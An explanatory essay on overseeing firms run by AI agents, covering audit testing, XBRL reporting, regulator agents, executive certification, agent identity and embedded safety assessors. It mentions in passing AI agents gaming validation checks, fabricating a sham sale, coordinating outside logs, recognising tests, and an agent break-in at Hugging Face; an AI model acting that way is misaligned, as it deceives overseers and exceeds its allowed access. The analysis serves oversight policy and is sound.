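Planted errors can also measure shared blind spots on actual audit work rather than on quiz questions. If two models each miss 20 of the same 200 planted errors, and 11 of those errors are missed by both, their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A firm paying for both could look for a pair whose misses overlap less.

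Firms can test partners in the same way, by planting wrong conclusions in some of the workpapers they review. Airports similarly test screeners by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. If a partner catches only two of ten planted conclusions, the review is close to a formality. The firm would have to correct every planted conclusion before anyone signed the audit opinion.

Models may behave differently if they recognise a test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often seemed to do in the simulated AI lab. Planted errors can also be obvious if they are badly made, like the stray decimals in Panda's altered statements. It would be safer to plant errors during ordinary audits and make them look like the other entries in the books.

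An audit firm that designed its own test would have a reason to make it easy. A regulator could instead choose the errors to plant in the test, keep them secret and publish each firm's recall and false positive rate. Errors invented by AI might leave out the kinds of fraud that AI tends to overlook, so the regulator should base some of them on frauds that people have already uncovered at real companies.

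## How much does machine-readable reporting let regulators and investors see?

Machine-readable reporting makes it easier for a regulator to decide which of several thousand companies deserve a closer look, because each figure carries a standard label that software can interpret. The SEC has required such labels in financial statements since 2009, using a standard called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language).

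### One labelled figure

Pellworth's income statement shows its sales as "400" in a column headed "$ millions". A person reads the headings and the cover page to work out what the figure means. In a machine-readable report, the figure also carries a label with several parts so that software can interpret it.

| Part of the label | In Pellworth's filing | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Revenue from contracts with customers | The figure is sales, not profit or cash |
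| Company | Pellworth's SEC registration number | The sales are Pellworth's |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December | They cover the whole year |
| Unit | US dollars | The figure counts money, not pumps |
| Scale | Millions | "400" means $400,000,000 |
| Precision | Nearest million | The exact figure is between $399.5 million and $400.5 million |

Software that checks sums has to account for the precision of the figures. Suppose pumps brought in $310.4 million and servicing $89.4 million, for a total of $399.8 million. Rounded to the nearest million, the parts are 310 and 89, which add up to 399, but the total is 400. Software that ignored precision would report a $1 million discrepancy.

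The concept comes from a shared list called a taxonomy. XBRL International's *AI and XBRL new horizons in regulatory data analysis* compares it to a detailed dictionary, because it gives each concept a standard name, a meaning and relationships to other concepts. XBRL International maintains the standard and promotes its use.

Companies used to file one version of a report for people and a separate labelled copy for software. In 2018 the SEC began to phase in Inline XBRL, which puts the labels inside the document that people read. This makes it harder for the figures people read to differ from the ones software extracts.

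### Screening every company at once

Suppose Pellworth's sales stayed at $400 million, but the amount its customers owed at the end of the year rose from $44 million to $77 million. The average time they take to pay is then:

last year: $44 million ÷ $400 million × 365 = 40 days

this year: $77 million ÷ $400 million × 365 = 70 days

An analyst following 60 companies might miss this warning sign. With machine-readable labels, a short program can do the same sums for every listed company and rank them by how much the figure has risen. The program gives the same answer every time and doesn't need a language model.

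The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) describes several programs of this kind that SEC staff have. One highlights potentially risky figures in a company's filings, and another compares figures and footnotes across companies and years. The labels also let the SEC's filing system check many filing fees automatically. That check can be complete because the filing contains everything needed to calculate the fee, whereas working out whether Pellworth's customers will pay requires information from outside the filing.

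The report describes two investigations in which enforcement staff analysed labelled data. One led to an action in 2023, and the other to charges against four companies in October 2024 over their cybersecurity disclosures. Staff say the violations would have been significantly harder to detect and pursue without it. These two investigations show that labelled data can help, but they don't show how often it leads staff to a fraud that nobody suspected.

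Labels cover only part of what companies file. Of the 55 types of form, schedule and statement that the report reviews, 43 require some machine-readable data and 12 require none. Even in those 43, much of the text has no labels, so software can find what Pellworth's customers owe more easily than management's explanation of why they owe it.

### Wrong labels and invented ones

Some labelling mistakes are easy to catch. If an agent entered the scale as thousands instead of millions, software would read Pellworth's sales as $400,000, and a comparison with last year would expose the mistake. Companies can also run free validation rules before they file, including one that checks for negative values where only zero or a positive number makes sense.

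A plausible mistake is harder to catch. Pellworth reports what its customers owe after subtracting the debts it expects never to collect. Suppose the full amount is $80 million and the reduced amount is $77 million. If an agent attached the label for the reduced amount to the $80 million, no simple rule would catch the error, because the figure would be positive, in dollars and close to the expected amount. Software would then calculate 73 days instead of 70.

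Companies can also create custom labels for items that the taxonomy does not cover. This is often reasonable, since a standard list cannot anticipate every business, but software that compares companies cannot interpret these labels. If 200 of 4,000 companies used custom labels for sales, a program that ranked companies using the standard label would leave those 200 out. A company with something to hide would therefore have a good reason to use custom labels.

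SEC staff can look for this with a program that picks out figures with custom labels. In 2023 they also published a sample letter of comments they might send companies about their labels. At an automated firm, custom labels may themselves be a useful warning. Pellworth's agents could search the whole taxonomy in seconds, so they would have less excuse than a hurried clerk for creating a custom label when a standard one already existed.

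Validation rules have the same weakness as the reconciliation checks in AccountingBench. An agent that has to produce a file with no warnings may pick whichever label clears the warning. The rules are public, so the agent can try many versions before it files one.

### Who gained from the US mandate

Early evidence suggested that trading became more expensive after the SEC introduced XBRL. Supporters had hoped the standard would help smaller investors, who could not afford to have people copy figures out of thousands of reports. Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014), in *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate*, studied trading around annual reports just after the first companies adopted it. The gap between buying and selling prices, which anyone who trades pays, widened at those companies compared with companies that had not yet adopted XBRL, probably because dealers feared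 better-informed traders.

Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Leveling the Playing Field Between Large and Small Institutions*. They compared how large and small institutions traded on annual reports before and after the mandate. Small institutions' trading became more responsive to the reports relative to large institutions' trading, which suggests that labels had reduced the small institutions' disadvantage.

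The two results are compatible, partly because the studies cover different periods. The SEC phased in the mandate between 2009 and 2011, starting with the largest companies. At first there were few labelled reports to compare, and in its first year under the mandate a company could label each footnote as a single block of text instead of labelling the figures inside it. Investors needed specialised software to get much out of these reports, and large trading firms were the most likely to have it. Later, more companies filed labelled reports, the labels became more detailed, and small funds could buy or download more tools.

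The studies also measure different things. Small institutions are still professional investors, so they could catch up with large ones while amateurs fell further behind both. The price gap reflects the risk dealers face from all these traders together. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring the price gap again over a longer period, using the same method and companies.

The SEC's report takes the view that labels reduced some investors' advantages, citing Bhattacharya and co-authors in support and Blankespoor and co-authors as contrary evidence. The studies it cites also disagree about whether labels made analysts' forecasts more accurate and companies' accounts easier to compare. There is stronger evidence that labels changed what companies did. According to the report, closer monitoring by outsiders led companies to disclose more figures and report earnings more consistently.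 This is a helpful version of the feedback loop in which companies adjust their wording to suit software.

If large funds get the best language-model tools first, the gap could widen again before cheaper tools close it. None of this research tests whether investors with better access to a company's figures are better at noticing false ones, which matters more for automated firms.

### Do language models still need labels?

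Software used to need labels because it could not reliably identify the sales figure on a page. Language models can read the page directly, so companies have begun to question why they should keep paying for labels.

Investors and finance chiefs disagreed about the value of XBRL labels in March 2026, at a meeting of advisers to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules. Lugo, in *As AI Advances, XBRL Faces Fresh Questions Over Cost and Value*, reports that Yin Luo of the research firm Wolfe Research said XBRL would retrieve figures far more accurately than AI interpreting broad stretches of text. Luo wanted every company to apply the labels the same way. Joe Holmes, chief accounting officer of Thermo Fisher Scientific, expected XBRL to eventually become obsolete and no longer be worth its cost. Richard Jones, FASB's chair, said a large investment firm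 had demonstrated an internal tool that compiles financial data without XBRL.

The tool shows that a well-funded investor can manage without labels, but not how many mistakes it makes or whether a smaller investor could build one. The published comparisons mostly favour labels. *Can AI be trusted with financial data?*, a 2025 study by Marcelo Farr and co-authors cited in the SEC's report, tested whether language models get the scale of a figure right. Models did much better when they received the figures in web-page or XBRL format, and XBRL almost eliminated errors of scale.

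Vakilzadeh (2025) argues in *XBRL in the Age of AI* that an agent connected to a database of XBRL figures gives more accurate and consistent analysis than one that reads the original filings or uses another financial database. Its answers are also easier to audit, since a person can trace each figure back to a labelled fact. This was a talk at a forum on data standards, where the audience was likely to be sympathetic. Newer models will probably make fewer errors with unlabelled filings, so the advantage in accuracy may shrink.

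Labels do not remove every ambiguity. Björn Fastabend of BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, asked a model the same question about companies whose revenue had increased and got five different results. In a post for XBRL International, he attributes the differences to the SEC's taxonomy rather than to hallucination. The taxonomy contains 80 concepts related to revenue, and the model had to guess which one he meant. A more exact question would have solved this, but an investor who asked only once would have received one confident answer and no sign that there were others.

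AI should also make labels cheaper to produce, which weakens the argument for dropping them. SEC staff estimate that a company spends 53 hours of its own time labeling each filing. A survey of 26 companies by XBRL US, which promotes the standard in the United States, suggested about 22. Larger companies typically pay outside providers another $5,000 to $30,000 a year. Pellworth's agents can already identify which ledger entries make up each total, so they could label the accounts at very little cost.

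Another reason to keep labels at an automated firm is that they commit the company to what its figures mean, as when Pellworth labels $400 million as revenue. If an investor's model instead infers the meaning from the page and gets it wrong, Pellworth can reply that it never said so. The commitment would be more useful if someone checked the labels, but in the United States the auditor's opinion does not have to cover them.

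Looking up labelled facts one at a time also has a drawback, because investors see only the facts they ask for. The SEC's report describes systems that keep all the XBRL data in an outside database and fetch only what a question requires. This is close to the remedy that worked best for Liu and Liu, placing the key facts next to the question. But an investor who never asked about loan conditions would still miss Pellworth's.

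### The SEC's roundtable

On 9 November 2026 the SEC held a roundtable called "Machine-Understandable Data in the Age of Super Intelligence". Commissioner Mark Uyeda opened it and Chairman Paul Atkins closed it, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data Closes With Remarks From Chairman Atkins* (2026). The agenda (XBRL US, 2026) covered how the market uses AI and machine-understandable data, how the SEC could better support both, and what risks and costs it should consider.

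The event was mainly a way for the SEC to gather information. The SEC's chief economist, Joshua White, said in the announcement (SEC, 2026) that feedback from market participants would help staff understand how investors use such data and how the SEC could help. White had argued in September that machines play a growing part in how people obtain and process financial data, according to XBRL International.

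The questions about risks and costs bear directly on the dispute between Luo and Holmes, and the SEC's decisions in 2026 lend some support to both sides. In June it adopted joint data standards with other federal financial regulators, as a 2022 law required. According to the SEC (2026), the standards establish common identifiers for companies, places, dates, currencies and some products. Atkins said they would reduce burdens on financial institutions and make data more accessible to investors. If every regulator used the same identifier for Pellworth, an investigator could match its accounts with what its bank reported about it, even if the two filings spelled its name differently.

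In October, however, the SEC proposed new disclosures about investment advisers' performance fees and chose not to require Inline XBRL for them, because of the burden on funds and their service providers. It also proposed a different format for reports on crypto assets. XBRL US objected that this would make the data harder to validate automatically and asked the SEC to use the XBRL model throughout.

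Atkins is wary of detailed mandates in general. In a March speech, summarised in Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*, he said that "disclosure checklists" cannot replace rules based on what a reasonable investor would consider important. But common labels work only if somebody prescribes them, because software could no longer compare companies if each one decided for itself which figures mattered and how to label them.

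### One search for European companies

The European Union has no single equivalent of EDGAR. Listed companies publish labelled annual reports, but each country stores them in its own archive. The European Single Access Point (ESAP) would put these reports on one free website run by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator.

ESAP is still in its early stages. The 2023 regulation that created it scheduled the first collection of documents for July 2026 and public access for July 2027, with more document types to follow until 2030. A panel at an ESMA conference on 24 November 2026 discussed whether ESAP will deliver what it promised to data users, according to XBRL International's announcement of the event.

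One reason for doubt is that the regulation does not require labels on everything. Many documents only have to be in a format that lets software extract the text. That would be an improvement, because an investor could find the reports of a hundred European pump makers in one search, but a person or a language model would still have to interpret any figure without a label.

Some national authorities have moved faster. XBRL International's *Latest News* (2026) reports that Finland's parliament passed a bill in October that will require almost every limited company to file its accounts in Inline XBRL. This could help with frauds involving two companies. Harnley, which took part in Pellworth's sham sale, might be a private company that publishes very little. If private companies also filed labelled accounts, an investigator could at least see whether a small mining-equipment maker like Harnley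 had enough business to need 2,000 pumps.

### Regulators with their own agents

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority wants to do more than search labelled accounts. In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said it intends to become an "agentic regulator". The National Law Review (2026) describes the central example, a "first responder" agent that will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions. The agent would draw on the FCA's data sets, which contain about a billion rows per day.

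The data already exists, but nothing published so far indicates that the agent has started operating. *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in June the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, was still talking about exploring the idea. By October, the FCA was describing what the agent will do. The table compares the agent with other tools at British and American regulators.

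| Regulator | Tool | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | First-responder agent for about 9,000 firms | Planned |
| FCA | AI tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms | In development, for 2028 |
| FCA | Generative AI to review documents that firms send in | Announced in 2026 |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Software that scans bids for public contracts for signs of collusion | In use |
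| CMA | Agents that look for harm to consumers | Planned |
| SEC | Programs that screen and compare labelled accounts | In use |

The tools in use mostly search for patterns and leave the rest to staff. The planned ones would take over some routine supervision so that staff can concentrate on complicated cases. The FCA has a strong practical reason to want this, because it already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, and will take on the 60,000 legal and accounting firms as well.

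The push came partly from the Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned and the FCA published in July 2026. Investment International's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* lists the review's seven recommendations, including to "build and adopt an AI-enabled agentic supervisory model". Others are to monitor the shift to autonomous models and adapt the rules to it, to lay the foundations for AI agents that handle money for customers, and to coordinate oversight across the system. The recommendations are for the board and executives to consider and don't commit the FCA to act.

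The review also warned that the FCA would need to adjust its tolerances and materiality thresholds so that closer monitoring does not discourage reasonable risk-taking. For example, if the agent wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,000 firms each week, staff would have to deal with 90 innocent firms a week, or 4,680 cases a year. Staff could raise the threshold, but then more guilty firms would escape. To choose a sensible threshold, the FCA would need to know the agent's recall and false positive rate, which it could measure by planting suspicious trades in old data.

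Firms would also adapt to the FCA's agent. XBRL International reports that the FCA plans to publish its rules in machine-readable form and collect data through direct connections to firms' systems. A firm could then have its agents continuously check their own conduct against the rules, but a dishonest firm could use the same rules to find out how far its agents could go before the FCA's agent reacted. The FCA would therefore have to keep its detection methods secret and vary them, even though its rules were public.

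The SEC limits its own software more strictly. It set up an AI task force in August 2025 to develop tools for detecting possible fraud, assessing risks and reviewing disclosures, but Atkins said in the March speech that detection by an algorithm cannot be "the sole basis of an SEC enforcement action". This protects companies from false alarms. It would also limit how many automated firms the SEC could deal with, since a person has to consider every case the software finds.

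### Raw transactions instead of summaries

The FCA's first responder would work from individual transactions, whereas XBRL labels totals that a company has already calculated. Someone reading Pellworth's sales figure of $400 million can't see the 100,000 invoices behind it or the judgements its agents made about which to include. A regulator with the invoices could calculate the total itself.

The bigger advantage is that regulators can compare both sides' reports of a transaction. When one investment firm buys shares from another in the UK, both must generally report the trade, and a false report from one will not match the other's. Suppose a regulator collected invoices from every company in the same way. If 200 of Pellworth's invoices named customers that had recorded no such purchase, the regulator could find all 200 without visiting anyone.

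The sham sale between Pellworth and Harnley would pass this test, because both companies recorded it. But a regulator with data from many companies can also trace payments across them. Suppose the agents send the $6 million to Harnley through a third company, in ten unequal payments. These look like ten ordinary purchases in Pellworth's books, and its auditor normally sees only Pellworth's side of the transactions. With data from all three companies, the regulator could follow the money back to Pellworth and see that it ended up with no more cash than it started with.

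Raw data also lets the regulator classify transactions the same way across companies. If Pellworth recorded a contractor's $2 million of repairs as new machinery, its summary would contain only the result of that decision. A regulator with the contractor's invoice could decide for itself how to classify the payment.

Transactions cannot fully replace the summary, because some of the most important figures are estimates. No invoice shows which debts Pellworth expects never to collect. Raw data is also only as reliable as the people or agents who enter it, and agents can invent thousands of rows as easily as one. A regulator would want both the summary and the transactions, so that it could check the company's total against the transactions and then concentrate on the estimates that explain any difference.

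The SEC does not collect ordinary companies' invoices, but some tax authorities come close to doing so. Italy, for example, routes most invoices between businesses through a government system. In finance, the largest American example of such detailed reporting is the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records orders and trades in US shares and options. The SEC ordered its creation after investigators took months to reconstruct the flash crash of 2010.

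Regulators are now reconsidering how much of this data they need. By early April 2026 the SEC had approved changes to cut the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (XBRL International, 2026), and on 16 April it opened a wide review of the system's future. The SEC and the US derivatives regulator have also jointly asked for views on cutting back reports on swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments (XBRL International, *Items tagged with "SEC*, 2026). In Europe, ESMA set out a plan in May for firms to report the same information only once (XBRL International, 2026).

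A regulator loses little by removing duplicate reports if the remaining report is reliable. But reports from the two sides of a trade are not duplicates, because the regulator can compare them. An agent that could search a billion rows a day would also make old data more valuable, including data that nobody had a use for when it was collected. Reviews of this kind tend to assume that any data beyond what staff can read is wasted, which was fair when people did the reading.

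### A correct label on a false figure

A label identifies what a number is meant to be, but the number can still be false. If $6 million of Pellworth's $400 million in sales is the sham sale to Harnley, the label still has the right concept, company, period, unit, scale and precision, and the file passes every validation rule.

The sham sale even improves the figure meant to serve as a warning. Harnley paid in full, so the sale adds to Pellworth's sales but not to what its customers owe. This cuts the calculated time customers take to pay from 71 days (77 ÷ 394 × 365) to 70, which moves Pellworth slightly down the list of companies to investigate.

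Other labelled figures might still reveal the fraud. Pellworth booked Harnley's worthless designs as an asset, so a program could flag that a pump maker which had never bought designs suddenly reported $6 million of them. But if it searched every company's accounts for similar jumps, it would also flag many companies that had bought designs for good reasons. To distinguish Pellworth from these companies, someone would have to ask the carrier about the delivery or count the pumps in the warehouse.

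## What could automated firms be made to reveal, and to whom?

Nothing in Pellworth's labelled accounts shows that agents run the company. The annual report might give a hint, because US companies must state how many people they employ if this matters to investors, and $400 million in sales is a lot for a company with hardly any staff. Lawmakers who wanted outsiders to know more could choose from four kinds of requirement.

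| Requirement | What it would reveal | Who could check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of AI use | What the company leaves to agents | Auditors, if the law made them | The wording is too vague to be false |
| Named responsible people | Who answers for the accounts or for part of the business | Regulators and courts | The named person knows too little to be guilty |
| Agent identifiers and logs | Whose agent acted, and what it did | Trading partners and investigators | Owners hide, or agents act outside the log |
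| Inside access | How the company works from day to day | The assessors, and whoever sees their evidence | The company limits what they see or publish |

They suit different audiences. Investors need something short that they can compare across companies, while an inspector can spend months on confidential files.

### More words about AI, less about its use

Companies already write a lot about AI, but most of it doesn't describe AI that they use. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) found 26,279 passages about AI in the filings of companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at some point between 2017 and 2025. Karasan counted a passage as describing actual use only if it named a technology, an application and the company or unit that was already using it. A statement that a company uses machine learning to route customer requests would qualify, but a statement that it plans to build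 such a system would not.

In annual reports, the average number of AI passages rose from 1.2 in 2017–2022 to 8.4 in 2023–2025, while the average number on actual use rose only from 0.3 to 1.3. Across all the filings, AI passages grew about sixfold and passages on actual use about threefold, so the share on actual use fell from about one in four to one in seven. Most of the growth was in general or unclear passages rather than in passages on plans or trials.

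Software that counted mentions of AI would have misled investors, especially in 2023. Passages mentioning AI rose by about 60% that year, but passages on its actual use did not begin to rise until a year later.

Karasan used a small language model to sort the passages. The model missed almost half of those describing actual use, so Karasan corrected the totals using 1,000 passages that a human had classified. The share fell by about half with or without the correction, which makes the main result fairly convincing. But a passage that doesn't describe use can still be informative, for example by explaining a risk. The study also cannot show whether companies use AI as much as they say, or use it without saying so.

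A general duty to discuss AI would probably produce more generalities. Pellworth could write that it "uses AI to improve efficiency across its operations", which is true but gives investors almost no information. Figures would be more useful, such as the share, by value, of purchases, sales and credit decisions that agents made without human approval. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking a similar measure for the whole economy. Each figure could carry a standard label, and an auditor could check the figure against the company's records.

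The rule would have to define approval carefully. If Pellworth's finance chief approved 1,200 purchases in an hour, at three seconds each, the company could report that a person approved all of them. Requiring it to report the time spent as well would reveal how brief each approval was.

Companies may have reasons to exaggerate their use of AI or to play it down. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. An automated firm might play down its use of AI if its customers preferred to deal with people, and a regulator would find that harder to notice because there would be no claim about AI to investigate.

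### What a signature means when nobody made the decision

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report in writing. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They must also take responsibility for internal controls and state that they have evaluated how well disclosure procedures work. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation was wilful.

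Pellworth's two executives could sign honestly without understanding any of the agents' decisions, because much of the certification covers only what they know. To keep executives from staying ignorant, the law requires controls that bring them important information from "others within" the company. Executives must also tell the auditor about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in internal controls. At Pellworth the "others" are agents, which are neither managers nor employees, so the fraud requirement may not cover an agent that invents a sale. Congress could fix that with a short amendment.

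Proving what an executive knew is difficult even with many witnesses. The first chief executive to stand trial under the act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified that Scrushy knew about the fraud, but the jury acquitted him in 2005. A prosecutor investigating Pellworth would have one finance chief to question and a log of what the agents told the executives. The log might settle what an executive knew, but it would contain no evidence against one who never asked the agents anything.

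Some penalties apply whether or not an executive knew about the error. Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover bonuses that executives earned on misstated figures, even if the executives did nothing wrong. A rule like this would give Pellworth's finance chief a reason to look closely at the agents' work, because the chief could lose a bonus over errors he or she didn't know about.

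The UK's senior managers regime instead holds individual managers accountable. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, though not manufacturers such as Pellworth. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager if it shows that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. The regulator does not have to prove that the manager knew of the breach.

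This test works better for automation because it depends on how the manager supervised the work. After a failed computer upgrade in 2018 locked customers of the bank TSB out of their accounts, the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready. Many managers could be liable in the same way, since most firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey relied on vendors' assurances about the AI systems they had bought.

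What counts as reasonable supervision of an AI agent is still unclear. If Pellworth were a bank, a regulator might expect its finance chief to test the system by planting false entries and arranging stock counts, and to keep the power to stop the agents, but not to read 100,000 invoices. A signature would then mean that someone had tested the system, which a person can honestly certify. A company could still hire someone with few assets and little influence to sign and take the blame. Regulators who approve managers in advance can refuse such a person, but the American certification doesn't require advance approval.

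### Tying every agent to an owner

A named manager is little help if nobody can tell which company an agent was acting for. *How to Count AIs* gives an invented example in which someone lets Claude speed up their home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

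The article distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law would need to establish. "Thin" identity links an agent's action to a person who can be held responsible for it. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting group of agents with shared goals, so that a penalty falls on the group that did the damage and gives it a reason to behave better.

To provide both, the article proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could pass on narrower permissions, such as buying valves for up to $5,000.

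Certificates would have helped Pellworth's auditor with the sham sale of 2,000 pumps. The auditor could have traced the order to Harnley's registered owner and, if that person also owned Pellworth, would have had a good reason to count the pumps. Fagan's ownerless newsletter could not have kept signing contracts, because it would have needed an owner on record. But a certificate, like a gateway's records, would not show whether Harnley wanted the pumps.

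The argument about thick identity is more speculative. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so *How to Count AIs* predicts that an A-corp's managing agents will guard its assets and share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that shared control with the wrong agents would waste their money and fail, leaving coherent ones that respond to fines. This depends on agents caring about the company's assets for long enough. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested was mainly sensitive to what its grader wanted, and an agent like that might not care much about a fine next year. Also, competition removes companies that lose money, but a fraudulent company can make money until someone discovers the fraud.

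Thin identity would be useful even if this argument is wrong. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). *How to Count AIs* lists this proposal among the approaches that could solve the thin problem but not the thick one. A supplier could check such an identifier before accepting an order, as a bank checks who is opening an account.

A register of owners is only as reliable as its entries, and a real owner can hide behind a friend or a chain of shell companies. Political support for a register can also disappear. In 2021 the United States passed a law requiring most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from the requirement.

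### Making companies keep the logs

A complete log can be better evidence than a clerk's memory, but only if the company still has it when someone asks for it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and personal credit, so most of what Pellworth's agents do would fall outside it. Six months would also be too short for an audit, because Pellworth could delete the log of a January sale by the end of July, months before its auditor did most of the year's testing. By comparison, auditors of US listed companies have to keep their own records for seven years.

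Storage would cost Pellworth very little. Suppose its agents exchange two million messages a day, averaging 5 kilobytes each. That is 10 gigabytes a day, or less than 4 terabytes a year. At $25 per terabyte per month, keeping a year's messages would cost about $90 a month. If including the documents that the agents read made the log a hundred times bigger, storage would cost about $9,000 a month, or about half a per cent of Pellworth's profit.

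Reading the log is the hard part. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside researchers went to OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. An investigator at an automated firm would also have to choose between reading a small sample and trusting another AI to read everything.

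A log mandate also misses activity outside the log. US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion since 2021 because staff discussed business on private messaging apps that the firms did not record. Pellworth's agents could similarly coordinate through a supplier's system or leave hints in shared documents. A gateway run by a third party would solve this only if the agents had no other way to reach the outside world.

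### Assessors inside the company

An outsider who works inside a company can ask about things that no form covers. The most advanced examples of such embedded assessors are at AI developers. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors in. But as late as 5 October, the two companies were still seeking strict control over what assessors could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it had not sought the right to approve the full text of reports.

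On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements.

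| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months, six people | Six weeks |
| Access | Like an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
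| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three assessors have the right to tell the public when redactions affect their reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The public would then get the conclusions, and a few people with a duty of confidentiality would get the evidence. A regulator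 could take the committee's place.

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of the access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but notes that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

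Restricting whom assessors can talk to could keep them from finding fraud, since employees expose more of it than any other group. If someone not on Apollo's approved list approaches the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone who wanted to report a problem discreetly might then stay silent. Pellworth has almost no staff to restrict, but it could similarly limit which agents an assessor questions.

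### What the unpublished evidence changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can learn from evidence a company does not publish. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. On 20 October METR published a review of the section on misalignment, which assesses whether the models might act against people's intentions and cause catastrophic harm. METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

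On 5 November METR reviewed another section, on the risks of AI speeding up Anthropic's own research, after reading both the private and public versions of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Someone who read only the public report could not have discovered this.

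An accurate sentence can mislead. Anthropic's public report stated that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which put the speed-up just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An investor would have a similar complaint if Pellworth described a profit of $19.98 million as "not yet $20 million" and withheld the exact figure.

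Readers have to take much of this on trust because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too, which would make the risks worse. That is a serious reason, but a company with something to hide could give it too. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss.

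### How a safety assessment differs from an audit

A financial auditor checks last year's accounts against detailed rules, and the law decides which companies need an audit and how often. The auditor's opinion uses standard wording, and the company cannot redact it. If Pellworth refused to show its auditor the bank records, the auditor could decline to give an opinion, and Pellworth could then lose its stock exchange listing. By contrast, an assessor who cannot read OpenAI's Slack can only mention this in the report.

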